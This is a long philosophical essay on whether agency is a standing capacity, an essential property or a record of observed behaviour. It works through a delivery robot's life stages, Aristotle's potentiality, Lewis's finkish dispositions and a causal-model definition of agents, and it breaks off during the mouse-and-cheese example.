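# Is Agency a Capacity, an Essential Attribute, or a Record of Observed Behaviour?

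## What is being asked, and the distinctions it rests on

Agency is, roughly, what separates things that act from things to which events merely happen. A hummingbird drinking from a flower and a dog chasing a ball are doing something, while a galaxy turning and a nose bleeding are mere happenings. Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* makes this distinction with examples like these and adds that it matters for how people explain and judge events. People explain a doing by its purpose, judge whether it succeeded and, if the doer is human, may ask for reasons. It would be a mistake to treat a mere happening in any of these ways. An agent is a system that has agency. Normal adult humans qualify on nearly every account. Plants, single cells, companies and robots are disputed, and it is often unclear what would justify calling any of them an agent.

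A delivery robot carries parcels along the pavement and steers round obstacles. Its owner switches it off from ten at night until seven the next morning. Is it an agent at midnight? One person might say yes because the robot is still able to deliver parcels, another because being an agent is part of what such a robot is, and a third because people watched it deliver parcels all day. A fourth might say no because the robot is doing nothing at midnight. The first three agree about this robot, but their reasons may not all apply to another one. A robot that has just left the factory has no record to cite, while one whose software somebody has erased still has its record, even if the other two reasons no longer apply.

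### Two uses of the word

Part of the trouble is verbal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* opens by defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise or manifestation of that capacity. On those definitions, the robot in the garage at midnight may well be an agent, provided it has kept the capacity, but there is no agency because it is not exercising that capacity.

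Other authors use "agency" for a capacity. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, write about reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards how to reach a goal. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they add that having this capacity makes a system an agent. Ferrero also calls agency a capacity, one that a temporarily unconscious person has but does not exercise. On this usage, if the robot in the garage has kept its capacity, it has agency all night.

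A single paper can use "agency" in both senses. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) say in a footnote that they use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. But their abstract describes agency as a "capacity to act upon the world". This inconsistency, if it is one, doesn't harm their argument, but it shows how easily two people could disagree about whether there is agency in the garage while agreeing on every fact about the robot.

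"Agent" is ambiguous in a similar way. Ferrero separates the agent as a kind of being from the agent as a role. If somebody grabs a man's arm and moves it, the man is not the agent of that movement, but he is still an agent. The robot clearly plays no agent's role at midnight. The dispute is over whether it is still the kind of thing that counts as an agent. Some remarks in the literature are hard to assign to either sense. The philosopher Alfred Mele, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports him, holds that the human agent is simply a human being who acts. "Who acts" could describe what someone is doing now or what she does in general, as in "a woman who sings". On the first reading, nobody in dreamless sleep would be an agent. But it would be unfair to hold Mele to that reading, because he was not discussing sleepers. He was rejecting the idea that some special desire inside a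 person plays the part of the agent.

### Having a capacity and using it

The contrast between a power and its use goes back to Aristotle, in *Metaphysics Book 9 (Θ)*, who declines to define it and asks his readers to grasp it from parallel cases. What is building stands to what is capable of building as the waking stands to the sleeping, and as a creature that is seeing stands to one that has sight but has its eyes shut. Present-day philosophers reach for humbler examples. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) a glass is fragile though nothing has broken it, and a person can raise her arm while it hangs at her side. A capacity, then, is a power that a system can have while it is not using it. An exercise of agency is an actual episode of acting towards a goal. (Aristotle was arguing against the Megarians, a rival school who held that a thing can act only while it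 is acting.)

"Potential" can mean that something could acquire a capacity, or that it already has one it isn't using. A crate of motors and circuit boards is a potential delivery robot in the first sense, because an engineer could make one out of it. A finished robot that is standing still is already able to deliver, and a sleeper likewise has the capacity to act. For Aristotle, earth is not yet potentially a statue, because it must first turn into metal, and materials are potentially a house only when nothing must be added, taken away or changed.

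Abilities also differ in how much they require of the surroundings. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general ability, because she is still trained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities, which draws this contrast, reserves "ability" for agents and their powers to perform actions, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. That convention is reasonable, but it prevents us from using "ability" to define an agent, because we would have to know which things are agents before crediting any of them with an ability. We can use "capacity" in the definition without this circularity.

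Calling agency a capacity does not, by itself, explain much. Ferrero concedes that "the capacity to act" is nearly empty as an account of agency, and that "the capacity to make things happen" is too broad, since it covers vinegar curdling milk. Somebody who holds that agency is a capacity therefore still has to say what it is a capacity for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents what has been the standard theory in the philosophy of action, on which agency is the capacity for intentional action. A being has this capacity when it has the right functional organization: its desires, beliefs and intentions, if it came to have them, would cause the right movements in the right way. Because the account concerns what these states would cause, it describes a standing condition, which could hold of someone fast asleep.

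### What a thing must be and what it happens to be

The other distinction is between properties a thing could not exist without and properties it could lack. As Roca-Royes notes in *Essential Properties and Individual Essences*, being human is commonly thought essential to Socrates. Being a philosopher plausibly is not, since he could have taken up his father's trade instead and still been Socrates.

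More exactly, a property P is essential to an object o if o has P and, necessarily, o has P if o exists. P is accidental to o if o has P but could have existed without it. Every property that an object has is either essential or accidental to it, and none is both. The condition "if o exists" is usually added to handle situations in which the object doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* uses the example of a dog named Emma. If Emma had never been born, she would not have been a dog or anything else. Without the condition, being a dog would therefore count as accidental to her, which seems wrong. Many philosophers now use "essential" more strictly, for properties that are part of what the object is.

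The word "essential" has another ordinary use that can mislead here. Abel and colleagues list four essential properties of agency: a system must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Anything must meet these conditions to have agency, but they leave open whether a particular thing that meets them had to do so. Being unmarried is essential to being a bachelor, yet most bachelors could have married. Similarly, all four conditions might be essential to agency even if every system that had agency could have existed without it.

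### Why "potential or essential?" is not a choice

A capacity is a power that a thing can have without using, and its exercise is the use of that power. A property is essential if the thing that has it could not have existed without it, and accidental otherwise. These two distinctions are independent, and examples of all four combinations are easy to find.

| | Essential | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
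| Capacity | An electron's power to repel other electrons, which it has even when no other electron is near | A woman's ability to speak French, which she keeps while she is silent |
| Exercise | A flame's burning: a flame that stops burning is no longer there | The same woman's speaking French on the telephone this morning |

A philosopher who thinks that electrons could have existed under different laws of nature will want another example for the top left cell. The flame is only meant to show that an activity can be essential to something. Nobody need think of it as an agent, since ants building a nest act in a sense in which fire does not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action observes. Accounts in theoretical biology on which an organism keeps itself in existence by its own metabolism may offer an example closer to agency for the flame's cell.

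The independence has one limit, because whatever a thing is doing it is, in at least a thin sense, able to do. If a thing could not exist without exercising some power, it could not exist without having that power either, so every entry in the bottom left cell must have a matching entry in the top left. The reverse does not hold, since the electron may spend a long time alone, having its power without exercising it.

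The question whether agency is potential or essential mixes two distinctions, one between potential and in use and the other between essential and accidental. Agency could be a capacity and also essential to the things that have it. It could also be a capacity that is essential to some agents and accidental to others, as a laptop might gain and lose the software that lets it act while a wolf could never have been anything but an agent.

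The answer also depends on which thing is supposed to have the property (its bearer). Aristotle remarks in passing that to be a builder is to be able to build. Nobody could be a builder without that capacity, so it is part of what a builder is. But the man who is the builder could have been a harper instead, so the capacity is accidental to him. For a robot, the bearer of agency might be the controller (the onboard computer that runs the software), the whole machine, the machine together with the street it works in, or the kind of machine it is. A capacity that is accidental to a particular assembly of metal and plastic may still be part of what it is to be a delivery robot.

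### One level from many observations

Abel and colleagues, following an earlier account by Barandiaran and colleagues, treat agency as something a system either has or lacks, though they leave room for a graded version. Chai and Railton prefer degrees. They list seven capacities: representing the environment and oneself, directing resources at goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning and monitoring one's own progress, learning from feedback, and doing all of this without outside control. A system can have more or less of each, so its agency is a profile across several dimensions. The larva of a sponge swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, but it cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room also ranks low overall. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent to some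 degree.

Treating agency as a matter of degree raises a further problem, because a system's performance varies from one observation to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer scores the delivery robot from 0 to 10. It scores 6 on Monday, when it finds a way round some roadworks, 2 on Tuesday, when it jams against a kerb, and 7 on Wednesday. On Wednesday night the observer finds it switched off and gives it 0. Its level of agency could be the latest score, which is 0, the mean, which is 3.75, or the highest, which is 7.

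These are three different rules, and they behave differently over time. If L(s) is the level observed at time s, the highest level observed up to time t is

R(t) = max L(s), taken over all observations with s ≤ t.

R can rise but never fall. The latest score goes up and down with whatever the robot is doing. The mean depends partly on the observer's habits. Someone who checks the garage ten times a night will lower it towards zero even if the robot hasn't changed. None of these rules specifies how to determine L. Chai and Railton would rather compare profiles than rank systems on a single scale, and if the robot planned best on Monday and learned most on Wednesday, it is not obvious which day should rank higher.

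On the grid, the robot's highest score so far is a fact about past exercises and about who was watching, not a capacity or a current exercise. This property is accidental, because the robot could have spent its whole existence in the packing crate and never had it. It can look essential because the robot cannot lose it once it has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on essential properties gives a similar example. A person who has been an Athenian soldier can never lose the property of having been one, but might never have become a soldier.

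### Four views and a test case

This section distinguishes four views of what makes a system an agent. On the capacity view, a system is an agent when it has the standing capacity to act, whether or not it is acting. On the essence view, a system is an agent when agency is part of what that system, or its kind, is. On the record view, a system's agency is the highest level of agency observed in it so far. On the exercise view, included mainly for contrast, a system is an agent only while it is acting.

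These labels are a reconstruction. None of the authors above uses them or compares the four views, which draw on literatures that have had little contact with one another. Most of the support for the capacity view comes from action theory, the metaphysics of powers, and computer scientists' attempts to define agents formally. The essence view draws on the metaphysics of essence and on theoretical biology. No one obviously defends the record view, and the most similar proposals are for measuring agency by degrees. The views also don't all answer the same question. The capacity and exercise views differ over whether an agent must be using its power, the essence view concerns how the power belongs to its bearer, and the record view is a rule for scoring. A person could consistently hold both the capacity and essence views.

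To see where they part, it helps to follow one delivery robot through its life.

- (A) The factory has assembled the robot, but nobody has installed any software.
- (B) A technician has installed the software, but nobody has ever switched the robot on.
- (C) The robot is delivering parcels and rerouting round obstacles.
- (D) Its owner has switched it off overnight.
- (E) A mechanic has removed the wheels and left the controller intact.
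- (F) After a year of service, somebody has wiped the software.

Some of these stages are useful to compare in pairs. At A and F the robot is the same hardware with no software, and apart from wear, the only difference is that by F it has made deliveries for a year. B and D are nearly as close. At both stages the software is installed and the power is off, but by D the robot has worked and people have seen it work. C and D differ only in whether the power is on. Stage E resembles a case philosophers discuss when writing about know-how, in which a retired ski instructor is no longer physically able to ski but could still teach others.

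Some philosophers would deny that the robot is an agent at any stage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, Barandiaran and colleagues require even a minimal agent to maintain itself by metabolism. On their account, bacteria qualify and artificial systems so far do not. If acting requires desires and beliefs, whether the robot acts depends on what it takes to have them. Daniel Dennett holds that ascribing them is appropriate when it yields successful predictions, and on that view there is no obvious reason to exclude the robot. A realist, who requires the right representational states inside the machine, may well conclude that the robot lacks them. This example assumes that what the robot does at stage C counts as acting. Readers who cannot accept that assumption can substitute a dog, at least for stages C and D, and ask about the dog while it is asleep.

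A cart with no motor or computer could follow the robot's usual route by accident. It breaks loose at the top of the street, glances off the kerbs at the right places, and stops at a customer's door. It never does so again. Chai and Railton draw a similar contrast between the swimming larva and a grain of sand tossed about by the current. They hold that the two are fundamentally different even if they move in a similar pattern. The cart was able to make the trip only in the sense that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it. Mele calls this simple ability, and distinguishes it from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. However, an observer who saw only the path would have the same behaviour to score for the cart and the robot.

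## Agency as a capacity a system keeps while it does nothing

On the capacity view, the delivery robot in its garage at midnight is an agent because it is still able to deliver parcels. Someone who denies this has to hold that the robot loses this ability at ten in the evening and regains it at seven in the morning. The Megarians, Aristotle's opponents, held something like this about every ability, so they thought that a man who isn't building cannot build. That sounds absurd, and the case for the capacity view begins with the reasons for rejecting it.

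### The builder who is not building

Aristotle begins with crafts. To be a builder is to be able to build, so if the Megarians are right, a man stops being a builder every time he puts down his tools. But people get a craft by learning it, and they lose it through forgetting, accident or the passing of time. None of these has happened to a builder who stops for lunch and then goes straight back to work, so the Megarians must explain how he got his craft back so quickly.

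The senses raise the same difficulty. A creature is blind if it lacks sight at an age when its kind naturally has it. If people have sight and hearing only while they are using them, a man with good eyes and ears goes blind and deaf many times a day. Also, nothing would be hot, cold or sweet while nobody was perceiving it.

Aristotle also argues that the Megarian view rules out change. If what isn't happening cannot happen, then someone who is sitting cannot stand up and will sit for ever. This argument is weaker than the others because it assumes that what cannot happen now never will. A Megarian could answer that the person acquires the power to stand at the moment they stand.

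The builder is harder to explain away. A Megarian might admit that training leaves a lasting trace in a man, and that this trace explains why he lays bricks well after a break when an untrained man does not, but refuse to call the trace a power. That admission already gives the capacity view what it needs, which is a lasting difference between two idle men that explains what each would do with a pile of bricks. The remaining dispute is about the word "can". Hikmet Unlu, who relies on Heidegger's reading of the *Metaphysics*, says the Megarians and Aristotle disagree about when a capacity is present. The Megarians think it is present when someone is enacting it, while Aristotle thinks it is present when someone possesses it.

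Aristotle then proposes that a thing is capable of doing something if its actually doing it would involve nothing impossible. This test excludes what could never happen, but it doesn't distinguish the builder from his brother, since it isn't impossible for the brother to build a house one day too.

### Learning a power and using it

Aristotle draws the missing distinction in *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), where he considers three reasons for calling someone a knower. She might belong to a kind of creature that can gain knowledge. She might have learned grammar, so she can use it whenever she likes if nothing prevents her. Or she might be using it now, as when she recognises a particular letter A.

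The untaught person and the grammarian who is not using her knowledge are both potential knowers, and Aristotle remarks that their two conditions have no separate names. The untaught person has to go through a long change under instruction before she can use grammar, while the grammarian only has to start using what she knows. Aristotle thinks that starting to use it is either no alteration at all or an alteration of a quite different sort, and that it would be absurd to say that building a house alters the builder.

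These levels distinguish an infant from a sleeping adult. Neither is signing a contract, but the adult only needs to wake up to be able to sign one, while the infant needs years of growth and teaching. Aristotle compares sleep to having knowledge without using it.

The comparison holds only for one capacity at a time. Aristotle thinks an animal already has its senses at birth, in the way an educated person has knowledge. A newborn who can turn towards the breast and suck keeps that capacity while asleep. So whether a sleeping infant is an agent depends on what agency is a capacity for. The infant probably qualifies if goal-directed movement is enough, but probably doesn't yet if agency requires intentions and plans.

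The capacity view is most plausible if it requires an agent to be like a trained grammarian at rest, who has an ability but isn't using it. If it required only the potential of an untaught person, who could learn grammar, a crate of robot parts would be hard to exclude. If it required actual use, it would be the same as the exercise view. A more principled reason is that training changes what a person is like, whereas using the training does not. If agency is a fact about what a system is like rather than what it is doing, a system should count as an agent once it has acquired the ability to act, even when it isn't using it.

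### What a system would do if it tried

None of this explains what having an unused power consists in. The most prominent family of answers appeals to what the agent would do if she willed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities states the best-known version, the conditional analysis, as follows:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

Here S is an agent and A is an action. The analysis is attractive because it defines ability without mentioning ability, and because it explains how an agent can have an ability it isn't using. A pianist on a train can play the piano because she would play if she sat down at one and tried. Mathematical versions of the capacity view likewise define an agent by what it would do in situations that may never arise.

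The analysis has difficulty with a person who is unable to try. Suppose a man is so afraid of spiders that he can't bring himself to try to touch one. If he did try, he would succeed, because nothing is wrong with his arm. The conditional is therefore true of him, yet in a clear sense he can't touch the spider. One response is to treat the conditional as an account of only the non-psychological part of an ability. That may be sensible for most purposes, but here it leaves out whatever enables a system to try, which is a large part of what makes it an agent.

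Someone in dreamless sleep can't try either, but we don't conclude that she has lost her abilities. She seems to differ from the man with the phobia in that she only has to wake up, while he would have to overcome his fear. If so, we need the levels of potentiality to distinguish the two cases, because the conditional can't do so by itself.

The analysis also wrongly rules out some abilities that people have. A good golfer sometimes tries an easy putt and misses, but she hasn't lost the ability to make such putts.

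Whether a robot ever tries to do anything is debatable, but we can state a similar conditional in terms of a stimulus and a response. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, discusses such an analysis of dispositions in general. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if struck. For the delivery robot, the stimulus could be an order and the response a delivery.

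Suppose somebody clamps the robot's wheels. An order now produces no delivery, so the conditional is false, but the clamp is only a mask, a circumstance that stops a capacity from showing without removing it. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile. If an order arrives at midnight, when the robot is switched off, the robot does nothing, so the simple conditional gives the Megarian answer unless we treat the off switch as a mask too or include switching the robot on in the stimulus.

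### When the test changes the thing tested

C. B. Martin found a more damaging problem. He imagined an "electro-fink", a machine connected to a dead wire. As soon as a conductor touches the wire, the machine makes it live. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is true, even though the untouched wire is dead. If the machine runs in reverse, it makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it. The conditional is then false, even though the untouched wire is live. In both cases, the test itself creates or removes the power. Lewis calls dispositions that would vanish in this way "finkish".

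Lewis considers two objections to the example. One is that the machine must either take a moment to react, in which case current will flow in that moment and the conditional is true after all, or react instantly, which makes the example too fantastic to learn from. Lewis replies that some responses take time. If the response in question is a flow of current large enough to electrocute someone, an ordinary fast circuit-breaker can interrupt the process halfway, and nothing has to happen instantly.

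The other way to resist is to say that the wire has a compound disposition, in that it would conduct if touched but is also disposed to lose that feature when touched. Lewis answers with the example of a sorcerer who likes a fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but he has resolved to cast a spell instantly to stop it breaking if anyone ever strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are fragile. If exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, his glass must be fragile too. The disposition that protects it belongs to the sorcerer, not the glass.

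Lewis's repair uses the idea of a causal basis, the property of a thing that joins with the stimulus to produce the response. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* gives the finished formula, which comes to this. A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. Nothing else about x's own make-up may be needed to complete the cause, though conditions outside x may be. The important words are "and kept B". The following can both be true:

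- If someone struck the glass, it would lose B.
- If someone struck the glass and it kept B, it would break.

The repaired analysis takes account only of the second.

The repair works well for robots. A parked robot might have a security system that will erase its software the moment anyone gives it an order. Until then, it has the same software as every other robot of its model, and that software would produce a delivery if the robot kept it, so the robot has the capacity. Another robot might have an empty memory and a technician ready to install the software as soon as an order arrives. An order would lead to a delivery, but this robot doesn't yet have the capacity, because nothing in it could serve as the basis. It would gain the capacity only because someone had tested for it.

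Lewis also notes that different fragile things may be fragile because of different properties. If agency is similar, its basis could be nervous tissue in a dog and circuitry in a robot. Some philosophers identify a disposition with its basis, which would make the dog's agency and the robot's different properties. Others identify it with having some suitable basis or other, a property the dog and the robot could share. The capacity view is easier to state in the second way, because it is supposed to give one reason for calling both of them agents.

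### What the repair leaves unsolved

*Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) describes a counterexample that Alexander Bird raised against Lewis's version. An antidote, in Bird's sense, interferes with the chain of events that begins with the stimulus and would otherwise end in the response. If someone swallows a poison and then takes its antidote, he lives, even though the poison still has the chemical property that makes it deadly. Likewise, the clamped robot has its software and receives its order but delivers nothing. Lewis's formula therefore deals with finks but not with every mask. We might add "and nothing interferes", but the list of things that could interfere has no obvious end, and if "interferes" just means "stops the power from showing", the analysis is circular.

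*Minkish dispositions* adds more familiar cases, in which a thing has a disposition but might not display it even when the right stimulus occurs. The golfer and her putt seem to be such a case. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) find that defining an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries runs into some of the same problems as the old conditional analysis. Martin concluded that no conditional can explain what a disposition is, and that having dispositions is a basic feature of the properties of things.

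The failure of the analysis probably shouldn't worry a defender of the capacity view very much. The view requires that powers can exist while nobody is using them, and everyone in this dispute agrees that an unbroken glass can be fragile. But the failure does rule out a simple test. We can't establish that a silent system has a capacity just by asking what it would do if prompted, or that it lacks one just because it would do nothing. We also have to know why it would behave that way.

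### Which abilities have to last

The capacity view has to be about general ability, which a tennis player keeps when she is miles from a court. If it were about specific ability, people would gain and lose parts of their agency as they moved about. Aristotle is less clear on this point. In a later chapter of the *Metaphysics*, he seems to say that someone has a power only when the thing to be acted on is present and in the right state. Taken literally, this would mean that a builder with no bricks cannot build, which is uncomfortably close to the Megarian view. A more charitable reading is that every power is a power to act under certain conditions, so a builder without bricks still has the power to build when bricks are available.

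Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific abilities are more basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one proposal is that a specific ability is a general ability plus something more, such as an opportunity. Another is that a general ability is just having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances. The first proposal suits the capacity view better, because it lets an agent's lasting state explain what she can do on each occasion. On the second proposal, we would need to know which circumstances matter before we could say whether an idle system has the general ability.

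Simon Kittle contrasts global abilities, which an agent could exercise in many different circumstances, with local ones, which she could exercise in only a few. A robot that can find its way round any town has a more global ability than one that works only on a single dry street, but both keep their ability overnight. Kadri Vihvelin contrasts narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, with wide ones, which also depend on her surroundings. Lewis's sorcerer shows why a capacity theorist might prefer narrow abilities. Philosophers also dispute whether agency itself could depend on a system's surroundings.

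### The power to refrain

A sleeping person does nothing because she is not using her powers, but someone who has decided to do nothing may still be exercising her agency.

Aristotle noticed that some powers can produce opposite results. A hot thing can only heat, but medical knowledge can produce either health or disease, because to understand health is also to understand its absence. When a hot thing meets something it can heat, it must do so. A doctor's knowledge can't work that way, or she would cure and sicken the same patient at once. Something else must determine which she does, and Aristotle says it is desire or choice.

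Some philosophers now place two-way powers of this kind at the centre of agency. Buckareff, in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, contrasts them with a sodium atom's power to lose an electron to a chlorine atom, which always shows itself in the same way given the same partner and conditions. A two-way power can show itself differently in the same conditions, so an agent with reasons for each of two options may choose either, or neither. Erasmus Mayr describes human agents' active powers as ones they can exercise or refrain from exercising, and Helen Steward extends two-way powers to agents that are not human. On views like theirs, exercising agency requires such a power. These views go beyond Aristotle, who thought that someone with a rational power must use it once she decisively wants to and the conditions are right.

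Buckareff doubts that two-way powers are basic. He argues that current accounts of them leave it unclear how an agent's reasons explain what she does, and commit their defenders to substance dualism, the doctrine that minds and bodies are different kinds of thing. He thinks two-way powers derive from other powers, although we may need the concept when we think about decisions.

This dispute affects whether machines count as agents. If a two-way power requires that either outcome be possible in exactly the same conditions, a robot whose program fixes its response to every situation would lack one, and so would a human being if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything she did. A capacity theorist who wants to count such robots as agents needs a weaker notion, perhaps closer to Aristotle's, on which a system's behaviour depends on its aim.

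On either notion, refraining can be a way of using the power. According to Buckareff, when an agent simply refrains from acting, her power manifests itself in her refraining and stays "at the ready" in case circumstances change. She may also refrain by keeping something as it is, as when she holds her arm still. A defender of the exercise view can also use this point to say that a woman who deliberately keeps quiet is exercising her agency, but this reply does not apply once she has fallen asleep.

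### The unused veto and the bunker

In an online forum discussion of what people mean by calling someone "agentic", one participant asked whether being agentic is a potential or an actuality, and gave two examples. The first is a person who can veto any decision in an organisation but seldom does, because she weighs the pros and cons and rarely finds a veto worthwhile, not because she is afraid or reluctant. The second is a person in a bunker while a battle goes on overhead. The smartest thing she can do is stay put, because starting anything would only create unnecessary risk.

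On the capacity view, a person with a veto is an agent even between meetings and on holiday, because she still has the power to use it. If Buckareff is right about refraining, she also uses that power whenever she considers a decision and lets it stand. A colleague who has the same veto but never reads the papers is an agent too, but he isn't refraining from anything, because the possibility of a veto never crosses his mind. An observer who had only the minutes could not tell them apart.

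The person in the bunker has lost some specific abilities, such as the ability to cross the street safely, but her general abilities are intact. Unlike a sack of flour in the same bunker, she stays there for a reason, and she would leave if the fighting stopped or the roof began to give way.

Another participant disagreed, replying that "agency" in that community means initiative, an inner quality that by its nature has to show in outward action. On this view, someone who holds a role but never carries it out lacks initiative, and so does someone who habitually starts things and lets them wither. The participant compared asking whether a person in the bunker is agentic, when circumstances rule out any effective action, to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The participant thought it better to look at central cases of the concept than at its edges.

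This answer is partly right. Initiative is a character trait, and we judge such traits in part by what people do when they get the chance. A rich man who has met many people in need and never given anything is not generous, although he is able to give. In the same way, a person could have the capacity to act and still lack initiative. But this doesn't support the exercise view, because initiative is a standing quality. A woman who is always founding companies is still enterprising while she sleeps. The answer also tells us little about the two original cases, because failing to act is evidence against initiative only when there was a good occasion to act. The veto-holder has rarely found one, and the person in the bunker has none.

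Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent has to start anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* mention an argument by Kieran Setiya that guidance without initiation can be enough for intentional agency. An example might be a helmsman who lets the current carry his boat along the right course, ready to turn the wheel if it drifts. He is in charge of where the boat goes even though he didn't start its movement and isn't altering it.

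### Could almost anything be an agent?

The main objection to the capacity view is that it could count nearly everything as an agent. People make computer chips from silicon and silicon from sand, so with enough work they could turn a beach into delivery robots. If the potential to become an agent is enough to make something an agent, the beach already is one.

Aristotle faces the same problem when he asks whether earth is potentially a man. He says that it isn't, and that even seed may not be, because it still has to enter something else and change. A thing that develops from a source within itself is potentially whatever it will become on its own if nothing outside hinders it. When the source is outside, as with a house, the materials must already be ready for use.

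Aristotle was discussing what things can become, so using his rule to set a limit on agency is a reconstruction. The adapted rule would be that a system has the capacity to act when it needs only an occasion to act, without being added to or rebuilt. The beach and the crate of robot parts both fail this test.

Lewis's analysis can't replace this limit, because it leaves us free to choose the stimulus. Take a robot with no software, and let the stimulus be "a technician installs the software and then gives an order". The robot's motors and circuits, together with that stimulus, would produce a delivery, so there is a sense in which even the empty robot is disposed to deliver parcels. We need the limit to classify installing software as part of making something that can act, rather than as an occasion for acting. This is a substantive addition to Lewis's analysis that doesn't follow from it.

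A sleeper wakes on her own, but the robot stays off until somebody presses the switch, so it would fail if we insisted on Aristotle's rule for things that develop from within. But pressing the switch doesn't change the robot's program or parts. Aristotle accepts that a sighted person needs something visible in front of her before she can see, and he doesn't conclude that she lacks sight until it appears. The switch seems more like the visible object than like the installation of software. A robot whose software is complete but encrypted, and which needs a short password before any of it will run, is a harder case. Someone would have to add very little, but the robot can do nothing without it. The limit is vague in cases like these, but it still excludes the beach.

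### The robot's stages

If what the working robot does counts as acting, the capacity view gives these verdicts:

| Stage | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assembled, no software | No | Somebody would have to add the software first |
| B. Software installed, never switched on | Yes | It needs only power and an order |
| C. Delivering parcels | Yes | It has the capacity and is using it |
| D. Switched off overnight | Yes | The switch masks the capacity without removing it |
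| E. Wheels removed, controller intact | Disputed | It can't deliver, but it may be able to do other things |
| F. Software wiped after a year of service | No | It has lost the capacity, whatever it did before |

The verdict about B may seem surprising, since nobody has ever seen this robot do anything. Aristotle thought that some powers, such as flute-playing, come only through practice, while others, such as the senses, are innate. The robot gets its capacity all at once from the technician, so in this respect its software is more like eyesight than musical skill. The behaviour of an exact duplicate can also be good evidence that the robot has the capacity. If a duplicate from the same factory delivered parcels yesterday, then by Lewis's principle about duplicates this robot has the same dispositions.

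At stage E the answer depends on which capacity matters. Under the limit on additions, the robot has lost the capacity to deliver, because a mechanic would have to put the wheels back. Someone who follows Vihvelin might still credit it with the general ability if the wheels are off for only an afternoon, since it has the narrow ability at most other times. The controller can still plan a route, and if it can also send a message asking for its wheels, it keeps some capacity to affect the world in pursuit of its goal. If the mechanic has disconnected the radio as well, only the capacity to plan remains, and a capacity theorist has to decide whether that is enough for agency when the robot can't carry out its plans.

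## Formal definitions in terms of what a system would do

The capacity to act has at least two parts. An agent must be able to settle on a course of action, and it must be able to make a difference by following it. A robot that can plan a route but has no wheels has only the first ability. Computer scientists have treated each part mathematically. On one definition, a system is an agent if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. Another proposal measures how many different futures a system could bring about. Both concern possibilities that may never be realised, as the conditional analysis of ability does, so both look like precise versions of the capacity view. That comparison is a reconstruction, since the proposals were made for other purposes.

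### The rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to do what it does. For example, a firm charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would charge something else. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

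Kenton and colleagues therefore propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation it might face. They contrast this with an earlier proposal that something is an agent if its behaviour has a short description in terms of an objective. That definition depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock might count as an agent.

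The test is harder to pass than it looks, because a delivery robot that steers round a dustbin may be following the same policy as yesterday, "if something is in the way, go round it". To find out whether it would adapt, someone has to change what its actions do, perhaps by swapping two wires so that the command for a left turn sends it right. The robot has adapted if it detects the error and reverses its commands, rather than sending the old ones and driving into the kerb.

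### Finding the mouse's goal

Kenton and colleagues make the test precise with a causal model, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the one would change the other. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but there is ice on the floor, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it aims right, its chance of success is

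0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it aims left, its chance is 0.30.

D, X and U describe a single trial. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on its causes. For X this is the slipperiness of the ice, for U it is where the cheese tends to be, and for D it is the mouse's decision rule.

If an experimenter interferes with one trial after the mouse has settled into a habit, the mouse has no chance to adjust. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter makes a lasting change, such as lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 in every trial, and waits until the mouse has finished learning. Aiming left now succeeds 70% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese will change its rule. The experimenter records this dependence as an arrow from the mechanism for U to the mechanism for D. To find all the arrows, the experimenter takes each pair of variables, holds everything else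 fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes.

The mouse's rule would also respond to a change in the ice. If p fell to 0.25, it would do better to aim away from the cheese. Further experiments are needed to separate what the mouse is after from what merely helps it get there:

- The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. Its rule stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Its rule responds to the cheese for a different reason, because in this model getting cheese leads to nothing further that could explain the response.
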